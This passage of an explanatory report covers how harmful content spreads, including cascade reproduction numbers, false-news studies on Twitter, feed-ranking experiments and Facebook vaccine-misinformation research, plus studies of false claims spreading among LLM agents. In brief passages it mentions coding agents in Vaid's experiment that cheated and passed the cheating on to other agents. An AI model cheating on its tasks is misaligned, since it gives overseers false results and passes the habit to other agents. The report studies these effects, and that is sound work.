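A harm score does not measure a post's reproduction number, *R*, because the judge sees only the output, while *R* also depends on who reads it and how many others they can reach. Two posts with the same harm score could have *R* values of 0.50 and 0.95, giving expected cascades of 2 and 20 posts.

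An experiment with AI agents supports the same point. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) had one of six Grok 4.3 agents pass a false claim to the agents linked to it. They repeated this with 36 invented tasks and varied the number of links per agent.

| Links per agent | Share of contacted agents that adopted the claim | Average number of agents that adopted it directly from the first |
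|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 33% | 1.67 |

*R*, as measured in this first step, rose from below 1 with two links to above 1 with five, although the claims were no more false or persuasive. The increase depends on each agent sending its message to everyone it is linked to. Niu and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model, adding links does not change *R* if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts.

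Once *R* reaches 1, the sum above is infinite. At exactly 1, a cascade still dies out eventually (unless every copy produces exactly one more), but rare enormous cascades make the average size infinite. Above 1, some cascades would grow forever if the audience were unlimited. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of producing two more and a 40% chance of producing none, so *R* is 1.2. Two-thirds of cascades die out, and the rest keep growing.

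Real audiences are finite, which makes the threshold at *R* = 1 less sharp. In simulations of 32 agents by Niu and colleagues, a false claim spread to at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs when *R* was 0.64 and in 19.6% when it was 1.20. In the experiment with six Grok agents, the researchers let 12 of the tasks run to the end. The claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links and 33% when each had either four or five, so an *R* above 1 in the first step did not lead to the claim reaching most of the group.

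Large cascades can occur even when *R* is below 1. Goel and colleagues simulated sharing among 25 million accounts, a few of which had up to a million followers. With an *R* of only about 0.5, their simulation reproduced how often real cascades reached 100 posts, because posts occasionally reached one of the accounts with a very large following. An evaluator who reports a low average *R* therefore also needs to know how unequal the accounts' audiences are.

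### True and false news on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) made the best-known use of these measures in *The spread of true and false news online*. They collected stories that any of six fact-checking organisations had investigated, then found matching posts through replies that linked to a fact-check. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people posted or reposted the stories more than 4.5 million times. The fact-checkers agreed with one another on 95–98% of verdicts.

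False stories spread more than true ones on every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They never went deeper than 10 steps, while the deepest false ones reached 19 or more. False stories also had greater breadth and structural virality.

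Popular accounts didn't explain the difference, since people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, among other things, Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Removing automated accounts did not change the main results. False stories also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, which may be part of why people shared them, though the data can't establish that.

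Fact-checkers might choose unusual stories, so Vosoughi and colleagues had students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The results were nearly identical to those from the fact-checked cascades. But an automated rumour detector had selected the new cascades, so both samples compare false rumours with true ones, not with ordinary accurate reporting.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, asked whether false news spreads in a different pattern or just produces bigger cascades, which are usually deeper and broader too. Suppose true stories have a reproduction number *R* of 0.50 and false ones, being 70% more likely to be shared, have an *R* of 0.85. The expected cascade size rises from 2 to 6.7, and the expected number of copies at the tenth step, *R*¹⁰, rises from 0.001 to 0.2. False stories would go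 deeper far more often, although the only difference is how likely people are to share them.

When Juul and Ugander compared same-size cascades of true and false stories, the differences in shape disappeared. If a true story and a false one had both reached 100 people, nobody could tell from their cascades which was which, according to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). Differences in shape remained, however, when Juul and Ugander applied the same method to videos, images, news and petitions.

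The evidence still supports the finding that false rumours spread to more people, most likely because each person who sees one is more likely to share it. This is the more important result for exposure-weighted harm, which doesn't depend on the route an output takes. The evidence no longer supports the claim that falsehood spreads in a distinctive way, so a platform can't identify false stories from the shape of their cascades.

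### When one contact isn't enough

The calculations with *R* assume simple contagion, in which a single contact can be enough to cause adoption and each contact has the same independent chance of doing so. If that chance is *p*, the chance of adoption after *k* contacts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 20%, the chance of adoption is 20% after one contact, 36% after two and 49% after three, so each contact adds less than the one before.

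In complex contagion, a single contact has little effect on a person or agent, but the chance of adoption rises steeply once enough contacts agree. An evaluator who planted one copy of a claim that spreads this way might measure an *R* near zero, even though the claim would take over if five agents repeated it at once.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) tests which pattern describes language-model agents. Banerjee and Moghaddas gave a model a prediction about the next day's temperature in Boston and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the prediction, from none to all ten. They then calculated the model's probability of answering "adopt" rather than "decline". This probability followed an S-shaped curve, as in complex contagion. The number of peers needed for a 50% chance of adoption depended on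 how reliable they were. For a plausible claim, it took 3 expert peers or about 9 unreliable ones.

The next experiment placed 30 agents in clustered or random networks with the same average number of links. In a clustered network, an agent's neighbours are mostly linked to one another. Many of these links are redundant under simple contagion because they keep leading to the same agents, but they can help a claim spread under complex contagion because an agent hears it from several neighbours. For a claim on the borderline of spreading, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing it in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. The difference was smaller, but in the same direction, with another model and with predictions about commuting times.

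A claim that had taken hold was also hard to remove. The researchers added agents that never stopped believing the claim. Once every other agent had adopted it, the researchers withdrew this pressure, but the others kept believing the claim even when it was implausible.

These results favour complex contagion, but the agents' instructions may have partly caused them. The standard prompt described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim once enough trusted peers do, which comes close to describing a threshold. Agents given a more credulous character adopted even implausible claims after hearing that one peer had, while sceptical agents never did. Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested only two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on claims that the agents couldn't check. Niu and colleagues found that a single contact was enough a third of the time with Grok 4.3. The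 type of contagion probably depends on the model, its instructions and the claim, so developers would need to test their own agents with both one contact and several.

### Missing links, unseen readers and rewritten copies

The choice between a star and a chain in Ana's example makes a large difference in real data. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt over 28,000 of the cascades from Vosoughi and colleagues, each with at least three posts. They chose the source of each reshare at random, giving more weight to either recent sharers or accounts with many followers, and made 100 versions at each of nine settings. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, two versions typically had less than a fifth of their links in common. Favouring recent sharers produced deeper cascades, and favouring popular accounts produced broader ones.

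No complete record exists of who got what from whom, so nobody can say which version of a cascade is right. Even a platform's log of every click may not show whether to credit the post that a user shared or another copy that the user saw first. The assumption that people share from accounts they follow has also become less reliable. DeVerna and colleagues report that at least half of the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. Size is a safer measure than depth or structural virality, because rearranging the links doesn't change the number of posts.

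Measuring a cascade's size by shares omits everyone who read the post without sharing it, so it can't replace a count of exposures. People can also pass on copies where researchers can't see them. If Ana emails a link to Ben and he posts it on a platform where he doesn't follow her, researchers will see two small cascades instead of one larger one.

On an encrypted service, most of the tree may be invisible. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2026) studied 5.2 million messages that users in India donated from 5,953 groups. They knew when a message appeared in each group but not where it came from, so they inferred the likely links from the timing. They then used a mathematical model of a tree to estimate the depth and breadth of the full cascade from the visible part. Among widely forwarded messages, harmful ones had deeper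 and broader cascades. They also reached more people, so size may explain some of the difference in shape, as it did on Twitter.

The WhatsApp researchers recognised altered copies using digital fingerprints that stay similar when someone crops an image or slightly edits a text. This method would miss a thorough paraphrase. AI agents routinely paraphrase, and they can also pass on an idea without copying any text, as the cheating coding agents did in Vaid's experiment.

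One remedy is to track content instead of wording. Niu and colleagues followed one false claim at a time and recorded whether each agent had received it, repeated it as true or rejected it. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that spread themselves between agents, and used a language model to judge whether the idea was still present after each step.

Judging by content risks the opposite error, counting a copy where there was none, because two agents running the same model may have the same idea independently. In Vaid's teams, a few agents cheated even after seeing only honest work. An evaluator needs a comparison group of such agents to estimate how many apparent copies would have appeared anyway and subtract them before calculating *R*.

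## Do ranking and sharing favour harmful content among people?

A per-output rate understates the harm that readers see if harmful posts get more exposure than harmless ones, and overstates it if they get less. Researchers have studied which happens on social media by altering people's feeds and by comparing how well different posts do. Public debate often mixes up three questions: whether ranking and sharing raise people's exposure to harmful posts, whether that exposure changes their attitudes, and whether they want to see such posts.

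The strongest evidence is about what people are shown. In several studies, ranking by engagement favoured angry and hostile political posts, but it has not consistently favoured unreliable ones. Researchers have found only small effects on attitudes, or none. What people click on also often differs from what they say they want.

### Ranked feeds and feeds in time order

Most large platforms predict how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger over each post, and show the posts with the highest predicted engagement first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the effects of this ranking on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking program would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They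 asked each user about all of these tweets in random order.

Of the political tweets that the program chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side. When tweets were shown in time order, the figures were 52% and 38%. The odds that a political tweet was hostile were therefore about 1.4 times as high when the program chose the tweets, a real advantage but far smaller than the fivefold one in the earlier example of a thousand posts. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the users, rated the tweets.

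The comparison covers only the top of each feed at one moment. It may also understate the program's influence, because earlier rankings helped determine which accounts people followed.

Outside researchers can rarely control a platform's ranking program, but the social network Bluesky lets them build their own feeds. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, who randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by expected engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of extreme users who post often.

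Engagement ranking increased exposure to toxic political posts compared with chronological order. Exposure to moral outrage and political content rose most, by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives a lower post-election figure of 57% for political posts. Political content isn't harmful in itself, so these figures don't measure harm.

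The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. Kellogg Insight attributes this to reducing the reach of the loudest accounts, regardless of what they posted. But Northwestern says the design also lowered the probability of toxic posts. If so, part of the reduction was built into the design.

Facebook's ranking increased users' exposure to uncivil content but reduced their exposure to untrustworthy sources. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a feed in time order during the 2020 US election. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

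Guess and colleagues found the share of untrustworthy content to be 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one, but changes to the ranking during the experiment complicate this finding. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes in that period to limit false claims about voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during the same period.

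By a rough calculation, if the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 59.1% of the share in time order, and the emergency changes had cut it by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed's share would have been about 78% of the share in time order (0.591 / 0.76). Ranking would still have reduced exposure, but by 22% instead of 41%. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the emergency changes' effect, so the true correction could be larger.

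Ranking can also change which kinds of sources people see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the first 100 posts in users' ranked and time-ordered feeds on X in 2023. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. An activist's post may be accurate, so this isn't direct evidence of harm either.

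Engagement ranking seems to favour whatever people react to, and they react more reliably to anger than to falsehood. The covariance between exposure and harm can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which harm an evaluator scores, the platform and the date.

### What people like and pass on

Some selection happens without a ranking program, because people choose what to like and share. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed more than 10 million posts that linked to news sites on seven platforms in January 2024. The researchers rated the sites by combining the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, to keep an account's popularity from distorting the results.

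Links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones. Low-quality links had an advantage on every platform, including Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement. Ranking therefore can't be the only cause, and users' own preferences may explain much of the advantage.

A 7% advantage is small. If it carried over fully into copying, a harmful share of 1% would grow to only 1.2% after three rounds, compared with 56% under the fivefold advantage. The effect on exposure may be even smaller. On X, the only one of the seven platforms with data on views, the relationship between quality and views was a fifth as strong as that between quality and engagement.

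Vosoughi and colleagues had earlier found that people were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. That effect looks much larger, but they studied rumours that fact-checkers had investigated, while Mosleh and colleagues also covered ordinary news. Mosleh and colleagues also rated sites instead of individual stories, so an accurate report on a poor site counted as low quality. That could hide a larger advantage for false stories.

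Comparing posts only within each user's account also leaves out differences in audience size between accounts. Suppose one account posts nine links to good sites and one to a poor site, and gets 1,000 views for each good link. Another posts one good link and nine poor ones, and gets 100 views for the good one. Both get 7% more views for a poor link, so the covariance between poor quality and views is positive within each account. Across all 20 links the covariance is negative, since half the links are poor but they receive only 18% of the views, because the account that posts most of them has a small audience.

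An evaluator who wants to know what the public sees needs the total engagement figures. Mosleh and colleagues found that high-quality news received far more engagement in total than low-quality news, but it was also much more common, so the totals don't show whether ranking and sharing favour harmful content.

In an experiment during the 2020 election, Facebook removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Those users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. This shows that resharing spreads a good deal of material from untrustworthy sources, but not that it favours such material over other political news.

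People also look for extreme content themselves. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions or links on other websites. These studies followed frequent claims by critics that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" to such channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues are among those who emphasise viewers' choices over recommendation. Changing the recommendations would do little to prevent views from subscriptions.

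### Rare for most people, common for a few

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that most people see little false content and that a small group sees most of it. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, using data on all American adults active on the two platforms. They counted content from pages, groups, accounts and websites that had repeatedly published misinformation.

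Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation there. The figure for Instagram was 0.1%. But 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources, about 13 times as much per person as everyone else. For the most exposed 2.5%, untrustworthy sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

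A platform-wide average would hide what that last group sees, just as it can hide abuse aimed at a few politicians.

Even when exposure to harmful content is low, an evaluator needs a matching figure for production to calculate the covariance and tell whether selection favours that content. If untrustworthy sources produced 0.5% of posts and received 1% of views, selection would be doubling their share. If they produced 5% of posts and received the same 1% of views, selection would be reducing readers' exposure to them.

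The figures also depend on what fact-checkers caught. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so Rizoiu argues that the study shows only that exposure to *detected* repeat offenders was rare. The measure can also overstate exposure to falsehoods, because not everything an untrustworthy source posts is false. The figures describe 2020, and Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues accept that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably as a result.

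### From exposure to attitudes

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment with nearly 16,000 volunteers. For three months around the 2020 election, they removed posts by the repeat offenders from the feeds of half the volunteers, which cut exposure to such posts in those feeds by about 70%. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, political polarization or trust in the media. They also found none among people who had previously seen a lot of this content, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

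Other experiments with Meta's help produced similar results:

- Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes from showing posts in time order.
- Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users and showed some of them less from sources that shared their politics, again with no detectable effect on attitudes.
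- Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements for six weeks. They detected no change in political knowledge, polarization or turnout.

Magdalena Wojcieszak worked on several of these studies. In the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*, she concludes from them that changing the algorithms greatly affects what people see and do in their feeds but does not influence their political opinions. She adds that people who see a lot of misinformation tend to already hold strong views and may seek it out.

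That conclusion fits Meta's platforms in late 2020 better than it fits social media in general. UTS notes that the experiment on untrustworthy sources removed only about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day, from feeds that Meta's emergency measures had already cleaned up. Three months is also a short time to change attitudes formed over decades.

Experiments that directly targeted hostile posts have found effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find political posts that showed several signs of partisan hostility or opposition to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved these posts up or down in people's X feeds for a week. The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very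 warm).

Moving the posts down cut exposure to them by 91% and made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group. Increasing exposure made people 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects are small, and the plausible range for the first is from almost zero to four degrees. But reducing and increasing exposure had opposite effects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

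Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. Over six months, their browser extension showed some of the 9,386 participants their usual feeds and the others one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower, and another added stories from 95 credible news outlets. On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

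| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on feelings about political parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Time order on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | About 70% less from untrustworthy sources | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off on X | Seven weeks | None detected |
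| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down on X | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts added higher up on X | One week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Six months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

The results may differ because switching to time order changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased political content, and these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post and left the rest of the feed mostly alone.

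Another possibility is that switching off a ranking program does not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked feed or to time order. Users who switched from time order to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative views on policy and current events, but switching from the ranked feed to time order had no such effect.

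Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow partly explain the result. People new to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, while people who left it kept following the same accounts. If they are right, Meta's experiments, which turned ranking off for people who had used it for years, could have missed effects that ranking had already had. But the two groups on X had chosen their original settings, so they may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. The shift towards conservative views shows that a feed can change opinions without changing how people feel about the parties, though such a shift isn't harm in itself.

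All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few users, so the effects could grow if a platform changed every feed and people who post for attention adapted. The evidence on whether changing a feed changes what users post is mixed. In the Bluesky experiment, engagement ranking did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. In another experiment, hiding toxic posts from people made their own later posts less toxic, according to one of its researchers in ProMarket, a University of Chicago economics publication.

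Exposure-weighted harm measures what people see, but the damage also depends on how each exposure affects them. A threat may frighten its target the first time they read it, while the tenth false story about an election may do little to someone who already believes the election was stolen. Some effects are also brief. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people reported less anger while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but their reported emotions showed no significant difference after the experiment ended.

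### Do people want to see it?

Platforms often treat engagement as a sign that people like what they see. Milli and colleagues checked this by showing users tweets and asking whether they wanted to see more like them. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the ranking program chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred time order, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when it ranked their feeds.

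The researchers then reordered each user's roughly 20 tweets according to the user's answers. These feeds contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked ones. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want would therefore remove some hostile content, but it may leave the kind they agree with.

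The experiment in ProMarket shows how what people engage with can differ from what they prefer. For six weeks in 2022, an extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and YouTube from some of the 742 participants. Posts and comments counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least two in ten people would find them rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Time on Facebook fell by about 9%, and a combined measure of engagement on the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People partly made up for this by spending more time on other social media, such as Reddit.

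In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for a future task reading similar posts. People wanted more money for some toxic posts, which suggests that they had been curious about them without enjoying them.

Ranking can promote hostile posts even when they aren't especially engaging. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A program that promotes political posts will promote the hostile ones too, much as rewarding a language model for correct answers can strengthen an unrewarded habit. A few enthusiastic users can also be enough to push a post up other people's feeds. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the Bluesky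 experiment engaged with the toxic or highly emotional posts that engagement ranking showed them.

Less hostile feeds don't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32.

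People do not always enjoy such feeds more. Users of Bluesky's diversified feed reported greater enjoyment after the election than users of the engagement feed. But participants in the test by Stray and colleagues reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of two of the five rankings. One added news, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. The ranking that added news was also one of the two that most clearly reduced hostility between the parties, so a platform that chose its feed by user satisfaction alone might have rejected it.

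## Does flagging or removing single items track or reduce total harm?

Platforms act on single items when they show a link to fewer people because fact-checkers flagged it as false, or when moderators delete a post that breaks the rules. Two studies of vaccine content on Facebook compare these decisions with what happened across the platform. One found that flagged links accounted for only a tiny part of the estimated harm. The other found that deleting posts did not clearly reduce engagement with anti-vaccine content.

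### From one headline to a whole platform

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much links on the platform discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine. They reasoned that a link does widespread damage only if many people see it and it changes their minds.

The researchers first measured persuasion in two survey experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes in detail. In the first experiment, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and after how willing they were to get vaccinated. Seeing one false claim lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely between claims, and a claim's being false was not enough to lower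 intentions.

Allen and colleagues tested 90 widely shared vaccine articles on another 10,122 people to find out what produced a headline's effect. Separate raters judged whether each headline was surprising, plausible, familiar or politically slanted, and whether it suggested that the vaccine damaged people's health. Only the suggestion of health damage consistently predicted a headline's effect. Once the analysis accounted for that suggestion, a headline's accuracy made no significant difference.

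The researchers then turned to 13,206 vaccine links that people had shared widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They combined crowd ratings with a language-processing program to predict how much each link would lower the intentions of someone who saw it, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Finally they multiplied each prediction by the link's views:

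effect per user = (the sum of effect per view × views, over all links) / number of users.

This measure is calculated like exposure-weighted harm, except that *h* is a predicted effect on readers instead of a judge's verdict, and the total is divided by the number of users instead of the number of exposures.

Flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. CIDRAP's *Study* reports that unflagged links implying the vaccine was harmful, which Allen and colleagues call "vaccine-skeptical", lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

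### Where the factor of 46 comes from

Flagged links did more damage per view, but they got only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, so flagged links got about one view for every 27 users. At 1.5 points per view, the average effect per user is 1.5 × 8.7 / 233 = 0.056 points, close to the published figure.

Because the sceptical links did less damage per view, they must have had more than 46 times as many views as the flagged links, or over 400 million. If each view did two-thirds as much damage as a view of a flagged link, they would have had about 600 million views.

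A single Chicago Tribune headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" had 54.9 million views. If each view had only a sixth of the effect of a view of a flagged link, the headline would have done as much damage as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but over 90% of people on social media read only the headline, according to Walsh in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*.

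The factor of 46 compares flagged links with unflagged ones, which only approximates a comparison of false stories with true ones. Sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, about 16 times as many as the flagged links, and some of their stories were probably false but unchecked. Fact-checkers have to choose which claims to check. For *Misinformation as a Harm*, Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 fact-checkers and found that they already consider how far a claim is likely to spread and how much harm it could do, though usually case by case.

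Flagging may also have helped create the gap. Facebook pushes flagged links down people's feeds, which partly explains their low view count. If flagging removed 90% of the views these links would otherwise have had, then without it they would have had 87 million views and lowered intentions by about 0.5 points, and the ratio would be about 5 instead of 46. Flagging would have to have removed nearly 98% of the views to account for the whole gap. Allen and colleagues don't separate the effect of flagging from a lack of interest in the links, so we can't tell from their figures how much total harm flagging prevented.

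### How much weight can the estimate bear?

Multiplying by views assumes that the tenth sceptical headline discourages a reader as much as the first. The experiments tested one headline at a time, so they can't confirm this. If later headlines add less, the estimate is too high, especially for the sceptical links, which the average user saw nearly two or more times. The sceptical links would probably still do more total harm than the flagged ones. The doctor headline alone reached over 20% of users, so even if only the first sceptical headline each person saw had any effect, the sceptical total would still be about four times the flagged total (again assuming two-thirds of the damage per view).

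The predictions also rest on 130 headlines that survey participants were asked to look at, while people scrolling through a feed may barely notice a post. That would inflate both totals but leave the ratio much the same. The ratio is more sensitive to omissions from the data, which covered links but not videos, photographs or plain text. VaccineNation therefore calls the result a lower bound, which is reasonable for the total. But if fabricated claims spread more often as videos and memes than as links, including those formats would narrow the gap between the two totals.

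A greater difficulty is that the estimated effect is on intentions to get vaccinated, not on actual vaccinations. Allen estimates that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical links, and Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes her calling this a "back-of-the-envelope estimate". A drop of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million users is 5.3 million people, so she is in effect assuming that a little over half of them went unvaccinated as a result.

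Later work gives some reason for caution. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from several experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. A loss of 1.5 points per view is consistent with that, and adds up to a large total only over hundreds of millions of views. HIFA's *The difference between COVID-19 vaccine intent and uptake* (2025) presents a more direct challenge, based on a study of 46 countries. Where exposure to misinformation was high, vaccination rates ended up above the intentions people had stated in 2020, and where it was low, they ended up below. But the countries also differed in vaccine supply, rules and initial intentions, so the comparison can't show how a headline affects the person who reads it.

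### Wrong weights or wrong categories?

The study only partly supports measuring what spreads, because weighting by views would not have been enough. Suppose an evaluator scores each link 1 for harm if a fact-checker flagged it and 0 if not, then weights the scores by views. She gets 0.3% and concludes that hardly any harmful vaccine content reached anyone. The doctor headline had 54.9 million views, but it adds nothing to her result because no fact-checker flagged it.

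She could instead correct the score but ignore how many people viewed each link. A judge who reads one headline at a time can rate how strongly it suggests that the vaccine is dangerous, the quality that predicted its effect in the experiments. These scores would let her identify the sceptical headlines, but the flagged links would still rank as the worst, and she might spend her time on links that few people saw. She needs to both correct the score and account for views to find the links that did the most damage.

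Allen and Rand argue in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* that researchers disagree about the size of the misinformation problem largely because they define it differently. Fabricated stories from disreputable sites are rare, but content that leaves people misinformed is common. Allen and Rand suggest judging whether content is misleading by testing how it affects people's beliefs. Facebook also found early signs during the vaccine rollout that a lot of content allowed by its rules might be causing harm in certain communities, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Studies the Spread of 'Vaccine Hesitancy'*.

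Counting misleading but true claims as harmful makes the category harder to define. The doctor had in fact died, and health officials were investigating. An accurate report of a genuine side effect would also lower vaccination intentions, so a score based on intentions alone would count it as harmful. *Quantifying Public Engagement With Science and Malinformation on COVID-19 Vaccines*, which studies true claims deliberately presented to mislead, accepts that the boundary of this category is unavoidably ambiguous. Checking a claim against the facts is a narrower task. An evaluator who scores AI-written news summaries must also choose whether to count only false claims or misleading true ones as well, and exposure data can't settle that choice.

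### Fewer posts, but not clearly less engagement

Removing posts is a stronger measure than flagging them. On 18 November 2020 Facebook took down Stop Mandatory Vaccination, one of its largest anti-vaccine pages. In December it said it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to all vaccines.

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups they had identified just before the first of these removals. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. The researchers fitted a forecasting model to each week's posts and engagement (likes and other reactions, comments and shares) over the previous year. They extended the forecast to February 2022 and compared it with what happened.

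They did the same for pages and groups that supported vaccination. News about vaccines should affect both sides, but Facebook's policies targeted only one, so a change that appears only on the anti-vaccine side is more likely to come from the policies.

| | Posts compared with forecast | Engagement compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | 27% lower (not significant) |
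| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% lower | 22% lower |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher |
| Pro-vaccine groups | 15% higher (not significant) | 9% higher (not significant) |

The anti-vaccine groups had a third as many posts as expected but a third more total engagement, so the average post got about four times the expected engagement. The remaining content may also have become worse. The odds that a post on an anti-vaccine page was about severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 41% higher than forecast.

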